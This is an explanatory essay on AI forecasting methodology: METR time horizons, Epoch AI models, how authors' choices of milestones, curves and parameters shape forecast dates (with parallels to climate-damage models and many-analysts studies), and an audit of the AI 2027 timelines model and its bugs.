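*L* is the loss, *N* the size of the model and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The difference *L* − *E* therefore measures how far the model's text departs, per token, from text by people. A judge who wants odds of *o* to 1 that a machine wrote a passage needs to read roughly

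*k* = *s* × ln(*o*)/(*L* − *E*)

tokens, where *s* is 1 for an ideal judge and higher for a real one. If *L* − *E* is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 20 to 1, an ideal judge needs 300 tokens. A person who is 50 times less efficient needs 15,000. Epoch AI reasons that a system whose work an expert can't tell from another expert's over a long enough passage could do that expert's job. The formula then gives the computing power needed to train it. This is an upper limit, since there may be cheaper ways to do the job than imitating people's writing perfectly.

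The losses are measured, but *s* and the required passage length are guesses, and the answer is extremely sensitive to them. Under DeepMind's formula, reducing *L* − *E* tenfold takes about three million times as much computing power, so a tenfold error in *s* changes the requirement by the same factor. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers refitted the data and found that DeepMind's published values for this formula were inaccurate, so a forecaster who had copied them correctly would still have had the wrong values. With the corrected exponents, the tenfold reduction takes roughly 400,000 times as much computing power.

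GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, is a model of the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, these raise effective compute, and higher effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The model solves for the investment path that is best for consumers over time, so AI spending follows from its assumptions, whereas Cotra had to project spending from trends.

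Its authors could draw on data for hardware prices and economic output. They had to assume how much effective compute would automate every task, and this largely sets the timing. The size of the boom depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI does a share *f* of tasks at no cost and workers move to the rest. For σ between 0 and 1, output then rises by a factor of

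1/(1 − *f*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If AI automates half of all tasks, output rises 2.4-fold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2 and 32-fold when it is 0.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, allows any value from 0 to 0.83 for a similar parameter.

### METR's time horizons

METR's work contains much more measurement. Its researchers give the same software tasks to AI systems and to paid professionals, and record how long the professionals take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, then fit a curve for each system:

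log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*).

Here *p* is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. A higher α means a more capable system, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Kwa and colleagues put it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. They then plot the horizons against release dates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the dates are not used to fit the curves, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not a consequence of the method.

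*t* still involves some guesswork. METR averages the times of successful attempts, but it had no usable times for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite and used an expert's figure instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest systems. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

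These problems affect METR's doubling time less than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in people's times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. He could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time. Even so, a forecaster who has to borrow one number from METR should prefer the doubling time.

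The choice among several doubling times affects the forecast. The last column below applies each one to a milestone that forecasters often use, a horizon of one working year.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Wait from a 40-hour to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 36 months |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 31 months |
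| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 24 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 20 months |

The last row comes from METR's newest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks for this update, again with estimated times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

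Each figure has a respected source, as with estimates of the brain's computing power, so forecasters need to explain their choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, uses 131 days because it covers the period in which developers have applied frontier AI to research.

A borrowed rate can also go out of date quickly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026) still used the seven-month doubling time and started from a one-hour horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies a horizon of about three hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

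Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she extended the long-run trend in time horizons to the end of the year, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. By March that forecast already felt much too conservative to her, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The time horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, which she had given roughly a one-in-five chance. She had far better data than in 2020 and had allowed for her source being out of date, but not by enough.

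*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI laboratory who liked METR's time horizons because "we have some base rates" for them and who planned around a four-month doubling time. But a doubling time describes the trend in a single series, and finding a base rate would require counting how many similar trends lasted as long as the forecast needs.

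### Checking that a citation supports an assumption

Once a reader has traced a borrowed number to its origin, four questions show whether it fits the forecast.

1. Is it the same quantity? Hernandez and Brown measured savings on an old image-recognition task, and Cotra needed savings on the most advanced systems. A time horizon is also easy to misread: it describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work unattended. The author of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoided a mismatch by taking the growth in horizons and the distribution of task lengths from the same METR tasks.
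2. Does the source cover the same range? Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship elsewhere will continue for tasks longer than anyone has tested.
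3. Were the conditions the same? METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a score that a computer can calculate. People at work deal with colleagues, unclear goals and years of context. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons.
4. How far does the forecast go beyond the data? The analysis in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves out systems with horizons above 16 hours and extends the line to a working year of 2,000 hours. That is at least seven doublings beyond the last usable measurement. The error bands cover variation between AI systems but not uncertainty about METR's tasks, a limit that the paper states openly.

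Time horizons can be much longer on benchmark tasks than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80 per cent success rate. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the METR horizons from a different index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a horizon on benchmark tasks may not transfer to a forecast of when AI can do a researcher's job.

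One critic of AI 2027 applied a similar test to its prose. AI 2027 says that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes" before 2027, when it begins to pay off hugely through a method called iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a system spends extra time and computation to produce better answers, and developers then train a new system to give those answers quickly. The scenario links to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which tested the idea on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and left a convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work. The critic concluded that the citation does not support the claim and that AI 2027 misuses its sources throughout.

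The first conclusion is largely right. The paper is evidence that the method works on small problems with clear answers, but success on those problems is a different quantity from general intelligence and covers a much narrower range of tasks. The second conclusion goes too far, because the critic worked through only one of the three reports cited in the passage and left the other two for a later review. A commenter replied that loose links are poor practice, but pointed out that no papers from 2027 exist yet and guessed that the authors meant someone would have a better version by then. The commenter also thought published criticism of the AI 2027 timeline models was much more concerning.

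The reply is fair but incomplete. No citation can establish that a method will succeed in the future, so a careful author separates what the source found from what the scenario assumes will follow. Here, one sentence could say that researchers have made the method work on toy problems, and a second that the scenario assumes it will work by 2027 on tasks whose quality is hard to judge. The reader can then see that the second sentence is the authors' belief. The importance of a citation also depends on which parts of the forecast rely on it. If this one fails, an episode in the story becomes less plausible but the dates in the timelines forecast don't change, whereas a bad source for a doubling time would change them.

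### Building scenarios from other people's numbers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built the scenarios in *The future of AI* mostly from borrowed material. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could matter to policymakers and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest by similarity, which resulted in five scenarios with two endings each. Every scenario opens with a list of its assumptions, so a reader who rejects an assumption knows which scenario to discount.

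The researchers started from published figures. They took the size of the largest training run of 2024, 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, from Epoch AI's database. Their upper limits were Epoch AI's estimate of what will be feasible by 2030 (10²⁹ operations) and the compute forecast from AI 2027. They based their estimates of AI's ability to do AI research on scores from METR's RE-Bench test, and compared those estimates with the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus.

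CFG used its own judgement to fill in the path between the starting point and the limit. Training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in the scenario where progress stalls and 3.5-fold in the one where it takes off, rates that CFG chose to match the stories. CFG also chose how quickly growth slows, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Without any slowdown, 2.5-fold growth would reach Epoch AI's limit by 2030, and 3.5-fold growth would exceed it more than eightfold. A graph of these figures illustrates the scenarios but isn't evidence for them. CFG is open about this, calling its benchmark figures demonstrative and asking readers to compare the scenarios with each other instead of relying on any single number.

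CFG also decided not to give the scenarios probabilities, so it doesn't have to defend numbers it has no good basis for. It has not ruled out building its own models, and says it is developing a broader set of quantitative analyses. Few AI scenario projects, if any, seem to have a stated policy of using only other people's predictive models.

A policy of taking parameters from published work would keep an organisation from inventing them to suit its story, but it could still choose the published ones that suit it. The result would also not be independent of the forecasts it draws on. CFG guarded against commercial bias by keeping people with direct industry affiliations out of its group of 20 expert reviewers. But the group included Kokotajlo and Lifland from AI 2027, Davidson, and a researcher from Epoch AI, so several reviewers had helped produce the forecasts behind the scenarios. If CFG's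 fastest scenario resembles AI 2027, that is only weak evidence that either is right.

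## How an author's beliefs enter a model

A model's author who takes every number from published work still has to decide which work to use and how to use it. The author's beliefs can enter the model at seven points, roughly in this order: the definition of the milestone, the choice of data, the shape of the equation, the numbers that the data don't determine, any factors added by hand, the errors that parameters share when one person sets them all, and the decision to stop revising.

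### The milestone and the data

Suppose that the best AI system has a time horizon of 8 hours, and two forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do a researcher's job. One thinks this takes tasks of 167 hours, a working month. The other thinks it takes 2,000 hours, a working year. They also need a doubling time, and METR's results can support either 4 months, from recent systems, or 7 months, from the longer record. The month is 4.4 doublings away and the year 8.0, which gives these waits:

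| Milestone | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 18 months | 31 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 32 months | 56 months |

The longest wait is about three times the shortest, although all four start from the same system and the same tests. If the wait begins in December 2026, the milestone arrives as early as mid-2028 or as late as the summer of 2031. Two of the waits are almost equal, at 31 and 32 months, even though they use different milestones and doubling times, so forecasters who agree on a date may still disagree about both.

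An author's belief about a milestone often shows in a gap between the milestone's name and the threshold the model uses for it. An author may write about "automating research" when the model only forecasts when AI will be able to complete month-long programming tasks. A reader can find the gap by replacing the name with the threshold wherever it appears.

Wording affects estimates even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move survey estimates of a single milestone by 10 to 15 years. But they don't attribute every disagreement to definitions, because people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

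There are good arguments for either doubling time. Recent systems are more like the ones in the forecast, while a longer record depends less on a few unusual releases. An author who expects AGI soon will probably find the first argument more convincing, just as a forecaster can pick a reference class that supports a preferred conclusion. Giving the forecast date for only one of the two periods is a warning sign.

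### The shape of the curve

The functional form is the shape of the equation that links the inputs to the forecast. Data often can't determine it, because different curves can pass close to the same points and diverge later. In the example, a steady doubling time of 4 months reaches a working year in 32 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it takes 23 months, and if each takes 10 per cent more, it takes 45. The first three doublings take 12 months in total at the steady rate, 11 if growth accelerates and 13 if it slows, and noisy measurements could easily hide these differences. The AI 2027 timelines forecast gives substantial weight to the accelerating curve, which is known as superexponential growth.

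The best-documented dispute over curves like these comes from climate economics. Integrated assessment models join a model of the climate to a model of the economy. The American government has used three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Each model needs a damage function, an equation for how much income the world loses at a given level of warming. In DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, it is

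*L* = 1/(1 + π₁*T* + π₂*T*²),

where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius and *L* is the share of output that remains.

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck objected that no theory leads to this equation and no data determine π₁ and π₂. Modellers choose values that give a loss of a few per cent at 2 to 4 degrees, because that matches common opinion. Studies of past weather cover short periods and small changes in temperature, so they can't show what 5 degrees of warming would do. Richard Tol, who developed another of the three models, had described part of it as ad hoc. In *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts* (2017), Diaz and Moore also call the usual form "compact (if arbitrary)".

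Pindyck later showed how easily one could justify using *T*³ instead of *T*² in the equation. Suppose π₁ is zero and 3 degrees of warming lowers output by 2 per cent in both versions. At 6 degrees, the loss is 7.5 per cent with the squared term and 14 per cent with the cubed term. Pindyck also thought warming was more likely to slow growth than to lower output by a fixed share. This distinction matters even more over a long period, since slowing growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year leaves output almost 10 per cent lower after a century.

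A forecaster of AI progress who plots only one curve has made the same kind of choice. The reader can ask for the next simplest curve that fits the data about as well, and the date it gives.

### Free parameters

A free parameter is a number in the model that the data do not fix and the author must choose. In the climate models the most important one is the discount rate, which sets how much less a loss counts for each year that it lies in the future. Economists often write it as

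*R* = δ + η*g*.

Here δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less the later they live, η describes how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, set δ near zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. Nordhaus, trying to match market data, set them at 1.5 per cent and 2. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Stern's discount rate is about 2 per cent and Nordhaus's is 5.5 per cent. At those rates, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $14 today for Stern and 47 cents for Nordhaus.

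Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Stern's results implied more than $200. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, attributes most of this gap to the discount rate and very little to the choice of model. He concludes that a modeller can obtain "almost any result one desires". A reader can find a parameter with this much influence by putting a rival's value into the model. Pindyck says that if the two had swapped assumptions, Stern would have found a low cost and Nordhaus a much higher one.

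Pindyck argued that drawing each parameter at random from a range does not solve this problem, though modellers often say it does. He said that the modeller makes up the ranges too, and that the draws go into an equation that may be wrong. In earlier work, he had found that three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts that people should be willing to pay to avoid the warming.

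The AI example has a similar problem. A forecaster who settles on a threshold of 167 hours and draws doubling times between 4 and 7 months gets waits of 18 to 31 months. That range leaves out every date that follows from a 2,000-hour threshold, even though it looks like a careful statement of uncertainty.

### Factors added by hand

After running a model, an author may multiply the result by a factor for something the equations leave out, such as regulation slowing progress or AI speeding up research. A 25 per cent slowdown turns the 32 months in the example into 40. Such factors can be sensible, as when Nordhaus added 25 per cent to the damages in DICE to cover effects that nobody had quantified. But an author can easily choose them to reach a particular date. Warning signs are a round number, a justification of only a sentence or two, and several factors that all move the date the same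 way.

Leaving a factor out is also a choice, since it amounts to assuming the factor has no effect. Metcalf and Stock (2017) give an example in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*. In 2006, the American agency responsible for fuel-economy standards gave no value to lower carbon emissions because published estimates varied so widely. A federal court ruled this arbitrary, since the value was "certainly not zero". In May 2008 the agency proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 for worldwide damage and zero for damage to the United States alone. By October its figures were $33 for worldwide damage and $2 for domestic damage.

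Metcalf and Stock defend the climate models partly by comparing them with this earlier practice. They argue that officials need a number and some measure of its uncertainty, and that a standard process the government keeps updating is better than the alternatives. In a 2015 summary, *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, they compared the models with five other approaches, including expert judgement. Each alternative failed several of their five criteria, one of which was that courts should not see the estimate as arbitrary. Weyant (2017) defended the models on different grounds in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, arguing that the uncertainty comes more from gaps in science and economics than from flaws in the models.

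Pindyck would rather ask a range of experts how likely various catastrophes are and do a simple calculation with their answers. He accepts that this is also a model and rests on opinion, but he thinks large models make the opinions harder to see. The modellers can fairly reply that he could single out the discount rate because they had written it down. Their defence is weaker for AI scenarios because nobody has to publish the year in which AI will automate research, whereas a court may require an agency to put a price on carbon.

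### Errors that point the same way

In an ad-hoc model, one person often sets all the parameters, and someone who is too optimistic about one is likely to be too optimistic about the rest. Suppose an author multiplies three guesses to get 32 months: 8 doublings, a doubling time of 4 months, and a delay factor of 1, meaning no delays. If each guess is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 2 (16 to 64 months). If all three errors go the same way, the result is off by a factor of 3.4 (under 10 months to 9 years).

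A simulation that draws each parameter separately assumes independent errors, so it gives a narrower range of dates than it would if the author's beliefs pushed every guess the same way. Testing one parameter at a time also doesn't reveal this shared bias. A reader can see its effect by shifting all the guesses at once toward an earlier date, then toward a later one. A team can reduce the bias by having different people set the parameters before anyone has seen the forecast date.

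### Stopping when the output looks right

An author who would look for a mistake after getting a surprising date may not look for one after getting the expected date. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants saw the results of six teaching programmes that had all raised test scores, then used a dataset to estimate the effect of a similar programme. In this dataset, 99 stood for a missing score, as the accompanying notes explained. The true effect was about zero, but applicants who forgot to remove the 99s got either the positive effect they expected or a surprising negative one, depending on their version of the data.

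Only 7.8 per cent of applicants in the group with the expected result noticed the problem on the first question. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised the detection rate by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 18 per cent. That estimate also uses a second question, and its statistical significance is borderline. Their preregistered comparison found an increase of 1.0 percentage point, which was not significant. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that expectations affect checking, but much better evidence that people miss errors, since over 90 per cent of both groups missed this one on the first question.

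If authors do check surprising results more carefully, honest mistakes will add up to a bias. Suppose 100 forecasters who expect AGI early each make one mistake, and 50 of the mistakes move the date a year earlier while 50 move it a year later. If the forecasters find and fix 80 per cent of the mistakes that make the date later but only 40 per cent of those that make it earlier, 10 mistakes that make it later and 30 that make it earlier will remain, so the published dates will be too early on average.

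Readers can rarely tell from a finished model when or why its author stopped revising it, so they need the earlier versions. A log of changes shows which changes the author made after seeing the model's first forecast date, and whether each one moved the date earlier or later. If nearly all of those changes moved the date closer to what the author already believed, the model is weak evidence for that belief. Davidson gives readers some of this information by admitting that he sometimes adjusted inputs after seeing the resulting probabilities.

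### How far honest choices spread results

Careful analysts with no motive to favour a result can still get very different answers from the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data on football matches and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds for dark-skinned players ranged from 11 per cent lower than for light-skinned players to almost three times as high, with a median of 31 per cent higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, "even by experts with honest intentions".

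In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where the variation comes from. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries and submitted their plans before running their models. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so there was no reward for a striking result.

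The teams ran 1,253 models that produced estimates. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

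Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences using the teams' expertise, their beliefs and 107 decisions they had made, such as which variables and statistical methods to use. Together, these factors explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the estimates. Teams with more expertise did not agree with each other any more closely.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since the data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policies. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had set out to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem to suit it. Engzell's point may account for part of the spread, but AI forecasters face the same problem, because "automating research" leaves at least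 as much room for interpretation as "support for social policies".

### Uncertainty and bias

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, whereas uncertainty is a scatter of answers around the truth. Averaging many models doesn't remove a bias that their authors share, and neither does giving a wider range, because the whole range may be too early or too late.

Researchers disagree about whether bias contributed to the spread in the immigration study. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed its data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. The data included each researcher's opinion of immigration laws, recorded before the analysis. Teams that wanted looser laws got more positive estimates than teams that wanted tougher ones. After statistical adjustments, the gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five design decisions accounted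 for about two-thirds of the gap. Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study missed the effect because it held constant the teams' design decisions, through which beliefs affect the results.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that the finding depends on a coding error that excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that it is no longer statistically significant once they correct the error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied making an error and stood by their conclusions. The unadjusted differences between the teams' averages were small, so it seems best to treat the question as open. Borjas and Breznau's argument about the original study still applies to forecasts, because checking whether two authors get the same date from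 the same inputs will miss any bias in how each author chose the inputs.

Caution can bias a model as easily as enthusiasm can, so a forecast that doesn't sound extreme may still be biased. Cotra's cautious adjustment to algorithmic progress, for instance, made her forecast less accurate. Moving a date later to avoid sounding alarmist distorts a forecast as much as moving it earlier to sound urgent.

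Conventional opinion can have the same effect. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck found that Nordhaus had supported his damage function with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a loss of 1 to 5 per cent of output for 4 degrees of warming. The panel had taken that figure from its own survey of several integrated assessment models. A modeller who fits a model to the accepted range and then cites that range as support for the model has added no evidence. The American government's working group on the social cost of carbon used a discount rate of 3 per cent because all its members could accept it, and did not claim that it was correct. The immigration teams may also have started from a conventional answer. They all began by reproducing a published study that had found no effect, and Borjas and Breznau suspect that this influenced the clustering of estimates around zero.

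### What the story adds

A scenario forecast adds a story to the date its model gives, and the story can make that date seem more likely than the model does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was bright and outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

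Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent without the invasion and 0.47 per cent with it. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to believe.

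But adding an event can never raise the probability. The chance that *A* and *B* both happen is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*),

which can't be higher than the chance of either one alone. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 26 per cent chance of coming true. Another plausible detail makes it more vivid and less probable.

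The 26 per cent is the chance of this one sequence of steps. AI could also automate research by the stated date through events that nobody wrote down, so the chance of the milestone is the total across all the ways of reaching it. A critic who multiplies the steps together and treats the result as the chance of the milestone will underestimate it, just as a reader absorbed in the story may overestimate it.

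The story can also affect the model. An author who has spent months making a rapid series of events fit together may start to find a short doubling time plausible. If the author then shortens the doubling time in the model, the model no longer gives the story independent support. Committing to the model's inputs before drafting the story would help prevent this.

Tversky and Kahneman found a partial remedy that readers can use. They asked people about the men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and about those who had had one and were also over 55. When the question asked for percentages, 65 per cent of people gave the narrower group the higher figure. When it asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent did. A reader of a scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the milestone arrives by the stated date, and in how many of those it arrives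 in the way the story describes.

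## Auditing a model: the AI 2027 timelines forecast

Outsiders can audit a model properly only if its authors publish the code, the parameters and the reasons for them. Lifland and Jurkovic published all three for the timelines forecast behind AI 2027, and the project offered to pay people who found mistakes. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, a reader who had found related problems. In December 2025 they answered titotal point by point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

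### What the forecast contains

The forecast's milestone is the superhuman coder. An AI company reaches it when it can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The simulations assume that no pandemic, war, regulation or voluntary pause delays progress.

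Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The time-horizon method extends the trend in METR's 80 per cent time horizon until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. These are the main inputs, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
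| Required horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | A compromise among METR trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Chance that doublings speed up, stay constant or slow down | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | Judgement, with some arguments |
| Change in each doubling time, if it changes | 10% | 10% | None given |
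| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Companies' private lead over public systems | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |

The program also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research on the way to the milestone.

The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. The forecaster estimates when an AI system will match the best human score, then adds time for each skill that real work requires but the test doesn't measure. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed, and two of them estimated the gaps. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

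| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

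The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch, so forecasters using the same method differed by up to five years. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which discusses FutureSearch's forecast, says that working inside any model makes it hard to consider every factor.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises the objection that forecasts of this type have a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the ones on the list. It also includes the reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work. Forecasters can express their view of this dispute in the row for anything overlooked, where FutureSearch allowed almost three times as long as Lifland. None of them based that row on how long past benchmarks took to lead to the abilities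 they were supposed to represent, which would have given it a base rate.

### Comparing the write-up with the code

The write-up fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the best RE-Bench scores and concludes that AI will match the best humans in 2026. titotal found that the simulation never uses this curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

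titotal originally also accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, but withdrew the charge after they pointed to the table that contained them. They defend adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, and note that the forecasters couldn't have had different dates if the program had used the fit directly. That is true, but a reader who saw the curve could easily have assumed that it produced the dates. The forecasters have since clarified the text.

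The RE-Bench scores couldn't determine the curve. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached, which implied that AI would never match the best humans. The forecasters reasonably rejected that ceiling, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and the best AI had only about 0.6. They set theirs at 2.0 and reported that changing it made little difference, but they tested only ceilings well above 1.5, the score they had defined as matching the best humans. With a ceiling of 1.4, the model would have predicted that AI never reaches that score. The write-up now says that the claim holds within the range they tested.

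A more serious problem was a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed METR's results alongside a steep curve that neither method had produced. Its caption said each doubling of the horizon got 15 per cent easier, but the simulations used 10 per cent. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph and cited new METR results as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to tell.

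The forecasters apologised and said they had meant the curve as a simplified illustration, but had run out of time to replace it with a real simulation. While preparing their reply, they also found that a bug had given the curve the wrong shape. They argue in the *Response* that the mistake weakened their own case, because the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical simulation, so the new results would have looked better against the real model. But readers had still been comparing the data with a curve that the model did not produce. The forecasters also accept that the new results were mostly evidence about how fast the horizon was doubling, not about whether the doublings were speeding up.

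### Running the model backwards

titotal found the most costly bug by running the equations from 2025 into the past, a check known as a backcast. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor *m*, which measures how much AI helps. Lifland's median estimates were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the milestone. The program used

*m* = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ᵖ,

where *p* is the share of the progress to the milestone that is complete. In 2025 *p* is 0, and for earlier years it is negative, which makes *m* less than 1. With Jurkovic's parameters, titotal got about 0.6 for 2022. That would mean AI had been slowing research down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

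Lifland had intended to apply exponential growth only to the part of *m* above 1:

*m* = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ᵖ.

Halfway to the milestone, the correct formula multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.87, but the published code multiplied it by 3.06. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model, and the other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. Overall AI progress at that point should therefore have been 1.43 times as fast as in 2024, but the code made it 2.03 times as fast. Fixing this one line of code moves Lifland's median nine months later.

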